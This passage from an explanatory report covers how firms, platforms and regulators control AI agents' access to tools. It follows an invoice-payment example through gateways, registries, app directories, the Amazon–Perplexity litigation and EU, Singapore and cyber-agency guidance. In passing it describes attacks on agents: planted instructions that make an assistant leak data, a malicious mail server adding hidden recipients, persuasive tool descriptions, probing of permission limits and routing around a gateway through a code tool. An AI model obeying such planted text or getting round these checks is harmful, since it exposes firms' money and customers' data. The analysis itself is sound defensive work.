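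Drafts help only if the reviewer notices the mistake. Delaying actions or making them reversible gives the firm another chance to catch it. The database could move deleted invoices to a separate folder for 30 days, and the payment system could hold each transfer to a new account until the next morning. Brandt would then get paid a day later. Some actions don't allow such a delay or reversal. For example, the sender can't take information back once an email has reached a stranger.

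### How a gateway judges a call

OpenPort also controls which tools an agent sees. A tool appears on the list only if the agent's credential has all the scopes the tool requires and no other policy hides it. The sales team's assistant would therefore not receive the definition of `create_payment`. This keeps an attacker who controls that assistant from learning which privileged tools exist. An agent might still guess a tool's name, so the gateway checks every call again in a fixed order.

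| Order | Check | Example of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential | The firm has withdrawn the assistant's key |
| 2 | Network | The call comes from an address outside the firm |
| 3 | Rate | The assistant has used up its calls for the minute |
| 4 | Scope | The key permits reading payments but not making them |
| 5 | Policy | The query covers five years of payments, and the limit is 90 days |
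| 6 | Organisation | The invoice belongs to a sister company |

The gateway records its decision and returns a reason code for the first check that failed. Zhu and colleagues recommend a response to each code. If a scope is missing, the agent should reload its tool list and request more access only with explicit approval. If the rate limit stopped the call, the agent should wait. Without such codes, an agent may keep retrying or look for another route to the same result.

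Precise refusals can help an attacker too. Muruaga assumes that an attacker can find the limits of an agent's permissions by observing which actions fail. OpenPort tells developers to keep secrets and the names of privileged tools out of error messages, but an agent that gets different codes for different failures still learns something about the rules.

A call that fails one of these checks must not create a draft, which keeps some junk out of the review queue. But OpenPort's reference program accepts up to 240 requests a minute from one key and network address, so a misled agent with valid permission could create drafts much faster than anyone could review them. The firm would need a far lower limit for creating drafts than for reading data.

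OpenPort is mainly a proposal, though Zhu and colleagues provide a small working program. Version 0.1.0 passed 20 unit tests and a basic test of six required functions, and it handled 80 malformed requests without a server error. The tests did not cover repeated actions, the fingerprint of the records or the completeness of the log. They ran no experiment with agents, so there are no figures for how many attacks OpenPort prevents, how much it reduces an agent's usefulness or how much delay it adds.

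OpenPort mostly checks one call at a time and sends risky ones to a person, while Muruaga's gateway checks each call against the session's earlier calls. A firm could use both. The pair rule would stop a suspicious email automatically, and the draft stage would give the clerk a chance to catch a payment to the wrong account.

A gateway works only if the agent can't go around it. To close the route through `run_code`, the firm should keep the payment credential in the gateway and have the payment system accept orders only from there. But if the gateway uses one credential for all agents, it has to apply each person's limits itself, and a fault in the gateway affects every agent.

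A check's position also limits what it can detect. A gateway between an agent and the malicious Postmark server of 2025 would have received an ordinary `send_mail` call, because the server added the hidden recipient afterwards. The customers' credentials permitted sending email, so a permission check would not have stopped the server from exposing their messages. To catch this, a firm would have to compare the message leaving the server with the one the agent wrote.

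### Do endpoint checks make registries unnecessary?

A firm could argue that it needs no registry for security, because its endpoints refuse harmful calls whatever tools its agents find. Stated in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Every harmful change has to pass an endpoint check.
2. The check refuses every harmful call.
3. The endpoint receives the call that the agent made.
4. The controls at and in front of the endpoint need no information from a registry.

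Many changes never go through such a check, because local tools act with the user's own permissions and many remote servers don't authenticate their callers. A firm can require authentication on its own systems but not on servers run by others. For local software and outside servers, an approved list may be the only point where someone decides whether the agent should connect.

The endpoint check doesn't stop the harmful calls in the cases of the forged invoice, the planted instruction, the leak through two endpoints and the mistaken deletion. An approved list of tools can't recognise a forged invoice either, but it can keep an agent from having a dangerous combination of tools. If an assistant that reads support tickets and customer data can't send anything out, a planted instruction can't make it leak the data. Muruaga makes this point about agents without an external communication tool.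 It holds only if the assistant has no other way to send data out, such as a code interpreter with network access.

The Postmark case shows that an endpoint may not receive what the agent sent. The mail service received a message with an extra recipient and had no copy of the original call to compare it with. An approved list with a fixed version could have kept the malicious update out. A stricter permission check at the mail service would not have helped if it still allowed customers to send email.

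The gateways in this section also depend on correct labels for each tool, which a registry can hold. Muruaga's pair rule works only if somebody has given each tool the right action type. If the mail provider adds a `forward_mail` tool and nobody marks it as sending data outside, the rule doesn't apply to it. OpenPort likewise depends on the operator to label each tool's risk correctly. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a registry that classifies every new tool's side effects and assigns it permissions and audit rules before an agent may use it. Each call would then go through checks on its arguments, policy, risk and budget.

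Public registries provide little protection. The official MCP Registry's entries don't contain tool definitions, let alone a verified account of each tool's effects. A firm that ignored public registries would mainly lose a convenient way to find tools, so the argument is nearly right about them. It is wrong about a private registry with reviewed versions and action types, because that registry can keep out a malicious server and supply the labels that the gateway's rules depend on.

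A sound endpoint check is enough to enforce a limit such as €5,000 per payment. To stop the €4,800 payment, the firm needs to know that Brandt's account number has changed, and neither a registry nor a token contains that information.

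## Who has the power to add or refuse a tool

The firm can't decide alone which tools its assistant uses. The payment provider has to publish `create_payment`, the host application has to support it, and the payment system has to accept the call. Other companies can therefore stop a payment the firm wants, and they can also add tools that nobody at the firm has looked at.

### Seven parties and what each controls

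One company can fill several roles. Anthropic develops the Claude models, makes applications that run them, and operates a directory of connectors, its name for MCP servers that people connect to Claude. Amazon runs a shop that other developers want their agents to use, and also makes its own shopping agent. The table lists the roles separately because each has different powers.

| Party | What it can add | What it can refuse | What it can see | Who can override it |
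|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Skill in using tools, through training | Requests it trained the model to turn down | Tool definitions and results, if it runs the model on its own computers | The firm, by using another model |
| Maker of the host application | Built-in tools and a directory of outside ones | Servers it won't list or connect to | Calls and results that pass through its service | Firms and users, by switching applications |
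| Registry operator | Catalogue entries | Entries that break its rules | What publishers submit, but not the calls | Anyone who gets the server another way |
| Employer's administrator | Approved servers for the staff | Servers and, in some applications, single tools | Activity logs, where the application keeps them | Employees who use a program outside the firm's control |
| User | Their own accounts, and other servers if the administrator permits it | A login, or a single call when the application asks | The conversation and the confirmation prompts | The administrator |
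| Tool publisher | New tools and changes to old ones | Callers at its MCP server | The arguments of each call to its tools | Nobody can make it keep offering a tool, but others can refuse the tool |
| Endpoint owner | Accounts, credentials and permissions for its service | Any call it recognises as unwanted | The call and its credential, but not always that an agent sent it | A user whose agent looks like an ordinary browser, or a court |

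A model developer refuses a tool mainly by training the model to refuse, which makes a refusal likely but not certain, whereas a payment system can enforce a €5,000 limit every time. A developer that has released its model for anyone to run usually can't see how people use the model or withdraw it.

The maker of the host application may see more than anyone else. According to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*, the data the company collects from tool calls includes all the parameters and the server's response. For `create_payment`, that would include Brandt's account number, the amount and the returned payment number. The operator of a public registry receives none of this data, so it wouldn't notice if a listed server began paying the wrong people.

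### Offers and vetoes

A party with the power to offer can give an agent a new route to some change. A party with a veto can close routes, but only those that need its permission. Let *R* be the set of routes to one particular change, such as a transfer to Brandt, and let *V<sub>r</sub>* be the parties that can veto route *r*. The agent can make the change if

∃ *r* ∈ *R* such that every party in *V<sub>r</sub>* permits *r*.

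An agent can reach a tool if at least one route to it is open, and a route is open only if everyone with a veto over it agrees. Adding a veto can therefore only reduce what the agent can reach, while adding a route can only increase it.

Suppose adding a tool requires the agreement of five parties, and each independently permits 90% of tools. About 59% of tools get through, since 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.59. If there are three separate routes to adding a tool, each with its own five parties, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.41<sup>3</sup>, or about 93%. Real parties don't decide independently, but the example shows how a few extra routes can undo the effect of many vetoes.

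A veto is most useful to the firm when it covers every route to the payment system. A registry operator can only keep people from finding the payment server in its own catalogue. An administrator can block the server in the applications the firm manages. The owner of the payment system can refuse payment orders from every route, because they all reach that system.

The power to offer tools can also be a power to block them when customers have no practical alternative. If nearly every customer chooses tools from one directory, leaving a tool out has almost the same effect as banning it.

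### What Anthropic and OpenAI admit to their directories

Anthropic and OpenAI both run directories of outside tools for their assistants, and both restrict tools that move money. Anthropic bars software that transfers money or other financial assets unless the company permits it in writing. OpenAI began accepting submissions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025). In April 2026, the guidelines in OpenAI's *Apps SDK* prohibited apps that transfer money or cryptocurrency or make investment trades. In July 2026, OpenAI moved its apps into a broader plugin directory.

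The payment provider's server would therefore normally fail to get into either directory, although many public servers can execute payments.

Accepted servers receive different amounts of scrutiny. Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it with the label "Community". It may then select servers that seem highly useful for a slower review, in which reviewers test every tool and which can earn a server the label "Verified". The tools run the same way under both labels, and Anthropic warns users that verification "isn't a security audit". A functional test can show that an invoice search returns the right invoices, but it may not reveal that the program also sends them elsewhere.

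Anthropic rejects a single `api_request` tool that can both fetch and delete data, and requires the publisher to split it. Publishers also have to label each tool as read-only or destructive, and Anthropic says missing labels accounted for 30% of rejections. Claude can run read-only tools without asking the user to confirm each call, but it always asks before running a destructive one. Because the label can determine whether the user is asked, a false label does more damage than a badly written description.

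OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid the kind of sales text that changed models' choices in Faghih's and Wang's experiments. OpenAI gives `pick_me` and `best` as examples of unacceptable tool names, and bars descriptions that tell the model to prefer one app over others. Anthropic rejects descriptions that promote products or interfere with calls to other tools.

The directories also limit who may publish a tool for a given service. OpenAI doesn't approve apps that are mainly unofficial connectors to someone else's service. Anthropic requires most developers to own or control the endpoints their software uses, though its review criteria also accept a service for which the developer legitimately relays calls. Such rules should exclude an impostor like the Postmark server of 2025. They also extend the endpoint owner's veto, because if a mail provider that dislikes agents declines to publish a connector,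 others may find it hard to publish one instead.

The customer's administrator can refuse a tool even after it is in the directory. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an Owner first adds a connector for the organisation, and members then log in with their own accounts. A Team member who can't add a connector sees a button to request it. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes three settings for a plugin: members may install it, everyone gets it by default, or the workspace disables it by default.

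For some apps, OpenAI also lets administrators choose individual actions. They can then decide in advance whether to enable all actions that the publisher adds later, only those that read data, or none. For other apps, administrators have to accept or refuse the whole app. For workspace agents, which customers build for repeated tasks, the builder sets the available actions and decides when users have to approve a call. An administrator's settings for ordinary conversations may therefore not apply to an agent that a colleague has built.

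### From publication to the first call

Suppose the payment provider publishes a new server with `create_payment`, and six months later adds `schedule_payment`, which orders a transfer for a future date. The firm's host application has a setting like OpenAI's for tools added later, and the administrator has set it to enable them all.

| Stage | `create_payment` on a new server | `schedule_payment`, added six months later |
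|---|---|---|
| Publication | Decision: the provider releases the server | Decision: the provider adds the tool |
| Official registry | Default: the registry accepts an entry that passes its automatic checks | Default: the entry stays the same, because it lists no tools |
| Host maker's directory | Decision: the maker refuses payment tools | No entry to update |
| Approval | Decision: the administrator adds the server by its address | Default: the address is still on the approved list |
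| Login | Decision: the clerk connects an account and grants `payments:create` | Default: the earlier permission still applies |
| Showing | Default: the host application shows every tool on the server | Default: the setting enables later tools |
| Confirmation | Decision: the clerk approves the payment | Decision: the clerk approves the payment |
| Endpoint check | Decision: the payment system applies the €5,000 limit that the provider set for such payments | Default: the payment system applies the same limit to future payments |

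Six decisions and two defaults precede the first `create_payment` call. For `schedule_payment`, only the provider and the clerk make a new decision. If the provider mistakenly labels that tool read-only, the host application may also skip the clerk's confirmation prompt, and the tool can then move money before anyone outside the provider has considered it.

The clerk still got access to `create_payment` after the directory's refusal because the administrator added the server as a custom connector, meaning one from outside the directory. Anthropic runs custom connectors on the same infrastructure as listed ones.

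The administrator could instead enable tools added later only if they read data. `schedule_payment` would then wait for approval, provided that it was labeled correctly. Disabling all tools added later doesn't depend on the label, but it would also hold back a harmless search tool until somebody had time to review it.

If a provider moves its listed server to a new address, existing Claude connections keep using the old one and appear as custom connectors. To switch to the new address, a user has to remove the connector and add it again.

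### Amazon's refusal of outside agents

An endpoint owner can block an agent only if it recognises the agent. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that Perplexity declined to add identifying text that would have let Amazon spot and block the assistant. Technical blocks and a letter demanding that Perplexity stop also failed, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

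In March 2026, a federal district court in California barred Perplexity's assistant from accessing Amazon. The court thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation even if customers had let the assistant into their accounts, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August.

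The appeal turned on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how the assistant works:

1. The user's browser fetches a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, with the user's instructions.
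3. Perplexity's servers return a command for the next step on the page.
4. The assistant carries out the command in the user's browser, which exchanges data with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court therefore concluded that the user accesses Amazon's store, using the assistant as a tool. It also worried that the opposite reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

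The two courts differed over whose permission was relevant. The district court asked whether Amazon had given Perplexity permission, while the appeals court treated the visit as that of a customer who already had an Amazon account. But the appeals court limited its ruling to this product and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." A court might rule differently on an agent that contacts Amazon from its developer's servers, or on a remote MCP server, which sends requests from its own machine.

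Amazon also kept its right to enforce its terms of use. Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ, a company that collected public data from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the hacking law, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban on hiQ. An endpoint owner that loses under the hacking law can therefore still get a court to back its refusal.

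Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December the district judge narrowed the amended suit but let claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). If the assistant contacts Amazon differently on those devices, the August ruling may not settle those claims.

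Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse the evening before the amended complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products that don't fit their shopping history.

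Perplexity accused Amazon of blocking agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in a brief with Mozilla, EleutherAI and others. The appeals court also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

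Amazon has its own interest in the outcome. In November it announced that customers could use text messages to have its Alexa for Shopping agent make purchases, according to CNA's *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa*. Its security concerns could still be sincere, since a shop can have both security and commercial reasons to block an agent. One test of those concerns is whether Amazon would admit a rival agent that identified itself and never stored a password, but its comparison with restaurants suggests that it wants to be free to refuse that agent too.

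### Gatekeepers and open catalogues

A company that runs both a directory and an assistant has a similar conflict of interest. It can block tools that would harm its customers, but also tools that compete with its own products.

The argument for a central gatekeeper is strongest where users can't find or judge the tools themselves. The database company MongoDB argues in *Fighting Tool Sprawl* (2026) that security staff can't review tools they don't know about. It cites a survey by Gravitee, in which only 14.4% of teams with agents past the planning phase had full security approval. A central catalogue gives staff one place to record reviews and coordinate a response when a tool turns out to be harmful.

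MongoDB concedes that public package sites still have problems with lookalike names and malicious packages. It wants each company to run its own registry and considers a shared public one premature. Its argument therefore supports letting each company's administrator decide which tools to allow, more than it supports leaving that decision to Anthropic or OpenAI. But Anthropic and OpenAI can remove a bad tool from a directory that many customers use, which no single administrator can do.

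OpenAI's guidelines also show how a gatekeeper could favour itself. An app should offer something that ChatGPT's core conversational features don't already support. This puts developers whose apps resemble a built-in feature at a disadvantage, and OpenAI can increase the overlap by adding features. The April 2026 version required apps to send buyers to the seller's own website and barred them from embedding another company's checkout. OpenAI's Instant Checkout was open only to selected marketplace partners.

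The rule about existing features may be meant to keep out apps that add nothing, and a company testing a payment service has good reason to start with a few partners. The guidelines show that OpenAI has the power to exclude rivals, but they don't record how it has used that power.

Anthropic answers the charge of favouritism by saying that everyone faces the same rules. In April 2026, its *Partnership FAQ* promised free listing, a single review process and no preferred connectors, and called the directory "a level playing field". The later Verified label fits that promise poorly, because Anthropic chooses which servers to consider for it. The directory also ranks servers by use, so new servers start low on the list and fewer people find them. This ranking can protect established publishers even if Anthropic treats every submission fairly.

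An open catalogue gives its operator less power to exclude a rival, but it leaves users to review each server themselves. A bank can give that job to its security staff, but a self-employed bookkeeper has no administrator and probably can't read a server's code. Subregistries can do the review instead, but the bookkeeper then has to know which to trust.

A company with security staff benefits from a wide choice of tools and the power to refuse them itself, while a person working alone benefits more from a directory whose operator has already refused the worst ones. Custom connectors let both use tools outside the directory. The easier these connectors are to use, the less the operator can harm a rival, and the less it can protect a user who connects to an unsafe server.

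### When each party relies on another's review

Like the official registry, other parties rely on someone else for review. Anthropic has publishers promise that their software is lawful and meets the company's policy. An administrator may take a directory listing as a sign that Anthropic has tested the server, and a clerk may assume that the administrator has tested it.

Suppose four parties could each catch 70% of harmful tools. If all four check independently, about 0.8% of harmful tools get through (0.3<sup>4</sup> = 0.0081). If three of them rely on the fourth, 30% get through. If all four assume that somebody else has checked, every harmful tool gets through. The firm can't easily tell these cases apart, because the tool has the same four approvals in each. Even if all four parties do review the tool, they may miss the same problems if they use the same scanner.

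Under the directory terms, publishers make their promises to Anthropic, not to the firm using the tool, so a firm that wants the same promises to rely on after a loss may need its own contract with the publisher. The official registry may list only a GitHub account name for the publisher. OpenAI requires developers to verify their identity and supply customer support contact details, so the firm at least knows whom to approach.

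The parties can't do each other's reviews, because they know different things. The payment provider knows its code, the host application's maker can compare a tool's label with the calls that pass through its service, and the firm's administrator knows which employees need to make payments. MongoDB recommends that a company registry record each tool's owner, version and review status, while security staff do the review. The review field for `schedule_payment` would be empty. If the host application treated an empty field as a refusal, the tool would stay off the clerk's list until somebody at the firm had examined it.

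## What laws and official guidance say about agents' access to tools

The review field for `schedule_payment` can stay empty for years unless a contract or a law requires somebody to fill it in. The European Union's AI Act has no rule about which tools an agent may have. It regulates AI systems mainly by their purpose and general-purpose models mainly by their capabilities, and tools matter only as part of those assessments. Singapore's government and six national cyber agencies recommend limits on the tool list, but their advice isn't binding. Other laws apply to what an agent does with its tools, such as the hacking law in the Amazon case, which covers access to computers.

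### Purpose decides the risk class

Most of the duties in the AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern high-risk systems. These form part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or serve a purpose listed in Annex III. The list includes selecting job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits, but not paying suppliers. The invoice assistant is therefore probably outside the high-risk rules both before and after it gets `create_payment`, even though the new tool can lose the firm thousands of euros.

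Two agents with the same tools can fall into different risk classes. An assistant with `read_mail`, a database search and `send_mail` is high-risk if it screens job applications, but not if it answers suppliers' questions about invoices.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

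### Adding a tool to a high-risk system

Suppose a company buys an assistant that ranks job applicants and, six months later, gives it a `reject_applicant` tool that sends rejections. Under the Act, the assistant's developer is the provider and the company is the deployer. The tool affects three of the Act's high-risk duties once those duties apply.

- Risk management (Article 9): the provider has to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Its original analysis covered bad rankings, but not rejections that go out by mistake.
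- Human oversight (Article 14): the provider has to design the system so that people can override or stop it. A recruiter could simply ignore a bad ranking, but has to stop a rejection before the assistant sends it.
- Logging (Article 12): the system has to record events automatically, including those that help to identify risks and substantial modifications. A log designed for rankings may not include calls to the new tool.

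The deployer has lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the system's provider, with the provider's duties, if it makes a "substantial modification" and the system remains high-risk. A substantial modification is a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. The modified system would then need a new assessment. If the original provider had planned for `reject_applicant` and assessed it, the company would only have to follow the provider's instructions.

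The Act's text does not settle what counts as foreseeing a tool. If it were enough for a provider's documentation to say that customers may connect any MCP server, that one sentence would cover thousands of tools that nobody had assessed. If the provider had to name every tool, a customer could become a provider by connecting one that the documentation left out. It seems more sensible to say that a provider has foreseen a tool if the provider's assessment covers the kind of action the tool performs, such as sending decisions to applicants without review.

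The same uncertainty affects older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, which a recital equates with a substantial modification. Adding a tool in 2028 could therefore bring an assistant released in 2026 under the high-risk rules.

Article 25 of the Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs. The term "tools" is broader here than functions an agent calls, and could include an MCP server. Suppliers that offer their tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so many of the MCP servers on GitHub would be too.

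### Tools in the assessment of general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for the models that run agents, and these have applied since August 2025. The strictest are for models with systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk if training a model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate other models under criteria in Annex XIII, which include a model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to". Tool access can therefore help bring a model under the stricter rules, but the Act doesn't ban the model from using particular tools.

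The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts wrote in a process run by the Commission, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance. Its chapter on safety and security lists access to tools as a source of systemic risk. Developers should test a model under the conditions they expect it to be used in, including the tools it will have. They also have to update their report on a model if a material change, such as access to additional tools, undermines their reasons for accepting its risks.

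Giving a new browser tool to every user of a model could plausibly require an update. One firm connecting `create_payment` hardly changes the risk from a model with millions of users, and the developer may never learn of it. The Code sets no threshold for tools that outsiders publish, so it is unclear whether a thousand new payment servers would require a developer to reassess its model.

Connecting a tool also doesn't make the firm a provider of the model, because it uses no training computation. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training.

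### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives much more direct advice about tools. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The minister announced the first version in January, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement by the responsible ministry, MDDI. IMDA published version 1.5 in May and updated it in June. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions.

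IMDA defines an agent's action space by its tools and its permissions on those tools. This is narrower than the effective action space, which also includes what the agent can achieve through other people. The framework recommends that organisations:

- give each agent only the tools and data that its task requires;
- enforce this with access controls, because a model may ignore an instruction not to use a tool;
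- let agents connect only to MCP servers on a list of trusted ones, and run code in a sandbox;
- require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments;
- refuse a new kind of action by default if nobody has set an approval policy for it.

Under the last measure, the host application would block calls to `schedule_payment` until someone at the firm had decided how to approve future-dated payments.

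In the framework, several organisations describe how they apply such limits. GovTech, the government's technology agency, introduced two coding assistants in October 2025 without access to any MCP servers. For the next phase, it prepared a route from a sandbox to approved servers, starting with the server for Figma, a design program. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent for its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that sets the employee records the agent may use and the maximum bank transfer. Secure hardware then checks every action against the credential. These are the organisations' own accounts, and they don't report how often the limits stopped a harmful action.

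IMDA also asks organisations to define which changes trigger a review, and gives "tool modifications" as an example. The depth of the review depends on the risk. Refining a prompt may need only a light review, a model update may need a full one, and a change that affects high-stakes decisions may need an immediate new risk assessment. The framework doesn't assign new tools to any of these levels, so organisations have to decide how thoroughly to review them.

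Dayos, another company in the framework, offers a method for such decisions. It scores each type of IT request by how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person can realistically review each step. Its agent resolves the lowest-risk 60% of requests. For another 30%, it proposes solutions that an engineer must approve, and it leaves the remaining 10% to people. By these criteria, `create_payment` would probably need approval for each call, because a transfer is hard to reverse and a clerk can check the account number beforehand.

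### Guidance from six cyber agencies

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is joint guidance from cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The guidance is for government, critical infrastructure and industry. It creates no legal duties, and its disclaimer describes the contents as general material that readers should not treat as legal advice.

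The most specific measure on tools in the agencies' guidance is to "restrict tool use to an approved allow list of tools and versions". Organisations should also verify regularly that the listed tools are secure. Listing versions guards against malicious updates like the one in the Postmark case. The agencies also recommend using a trusted registry of third-party components and keeping persuasive language out of tool descriptions. A separate registry should record the agents themselves, and services should refuse any agent that isn't in it.

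The measure on tool lists is in a chapter mainly for developers and vendors. Operators, such as the firm with the invoice assistant, "may want to reference" that chapter when they choose a product. But a vendor can't know which servers each customer will connect later, so the firm also needs its own list.

One scenario in the guidance closely resembles the firm's situation. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at launch. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool the agent uses, which lets them change contracts and approve payments with the agent's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking permissions for every request and issuing temporary credentials for high-impact actions. They also say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide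 which actions need human approval.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read strictly, this rules out `create_payment`. But the same guidance explains how people should approve agents' high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took any. The firm could reasonably either leave the tool out or add it and require a person to approve every payment.

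### NIST's work on agent security and identity

The US standards institute, NIST, started its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes an accompanying request for information on agent security, with responses due by 9 March, and an accompanying concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, with comments due by 2 April. According to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards*, NIST's cybersecurity centre wants to show how existing identity standards can work for software agents.

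The law firm Pillsbury expects the project to explore how to authenticate agents, define their permissions and enforce them in companies' systems. That work concerns the endpoint check more than the tool list. Both documents sought comments, so neither provided a measure to apply to `create_payment`. NIST's work isn't binding, but Pillsbury notes that NIST frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and what buyers require. A bank could, for instance, use its contracts to require suppliers to follow a future NIST standard.

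### Six months after launch

The firm has used its invoice assistant for six months to read mail, search invoices and write to suppliers. It now gives the assistant the `create_payment` tool. The table compares the firm's position with that of the company whose recruitment assistant gains `reject_applicant`.

| Text | Who reassesses | Who keeps records | Who approves | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
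| AI Act, invoice assistant | Nobody has to under the high-risk rules | Nobody has to under the high-risk rules | Nobody has to under the high-risk rules | Little, while the purpose stays the same |
| AI Act, recruitment assistant, from December 2027 | The provider, or the deployer after a substantial modification | Provider and deployer keep the logs they control | No general approval rule for each call, but people must be able to intervene | Whether the provider foresaw the tool |
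| Code of Practice | The model's developer, if the change is material for the model | The developer, in its report on the model | Nobody has to approve the firm's tool | When many outside tools add up to a material change |
| IMDA | The firm, through its change review | The firm, with priority for financial transactions | A person at the firm, before a payment | How thorough the review of a new tool should be |
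| Australian Signals Directorate | Developers, vendors and the firm | The firm, in logs that people can read | A person, before high-impact actions | Whether an agent should make payments at all |

The last two rows are recommendations. Adding `create_payment` without a review would not breach a legal duty under any of the four texts, but the firm would still bear the loss if the assistant paid the wrong person. Other laws may also apply. For example, if the assistant handles personal data, EU data protection law requires the firm to protect that data, whichever tools the assistant uses.

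In a firm that follows IMDA's advice, managers would decide whether agents may make payments, the product team would test the tool, and the security team would set the technical limits. The clerk would need to know that the assistant can now move money. The firm should also check its contract with the payment provider for terms on security and data protection.

For record-keeping, Darapaneni and colleagues propose a log that links each action's source data, recommendation, decision and effect. For a payment to Brandt, it would connect the email, the invoice, the clerk's approval and the transfer. The payment system's own log would contain only the transfer.

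### What a regulator could learn from public catalogues

A regulator could not learn from any of these texts how many firms have given their agents a payment tool, but public catalogues provide some evidence. Stein counted the payment servers in them and also tried this kind of monitoring with UK financial authorities.

A regulator could repeat the count every month. The official registry doesn't store tool definitions, so the regulator's staff would have to get them from the servers' code or documentation. They could then see which new kinds of action developers are automating, who publishes the tools and which banks or shops the tools connect to. If tools for opening bank accounts began to spread, the regulator could warn banks before the first reports of fraud. The monitoring would cost little and need no new legal powers.

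Private tools would not appear in the count. If *P* is the number of public payment servers and *h* is the share of all payment servers that companies keep private, the total is

*N* = *P* / (1 − *h*).

Stein counted 1,578 public payment servers in February 2026. The total is 3,156 if half of all payment servers are private, and 15,780 if 90% are. The catalogue contains no information about *h*, the private share. The trend in the public count can also mislead, because the count would double if the private share fell from 90% to 80% while the total stayed the same.

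A regulator that counts payment tools will also miss assistants that pay suppliers through a general-purpose tool such as `run_code`. If the regulator attached duties to every published payment tool, some developers would keep their tools private or describe them vaguely, and the data would get worse. The counts are therefore more useful as an early warning than as a basis for licensing individual tools.

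To learn about private tools, the regulator would have to ask the companies that use them. With a random sample of 385 firms, it could estimate the share whose agents can make payments, with a margin of error of about five percentage points at 95% confidence. This assumes every firm answers and knows which tools its agents have, but many firms lack a reliable inventory.

Banks receive every payment order, whether the tool that sent it is public or private, so a financial regulator could ask them to count the orders that come from agents. The banks would still miss orders from agents that log in with a customer's password.
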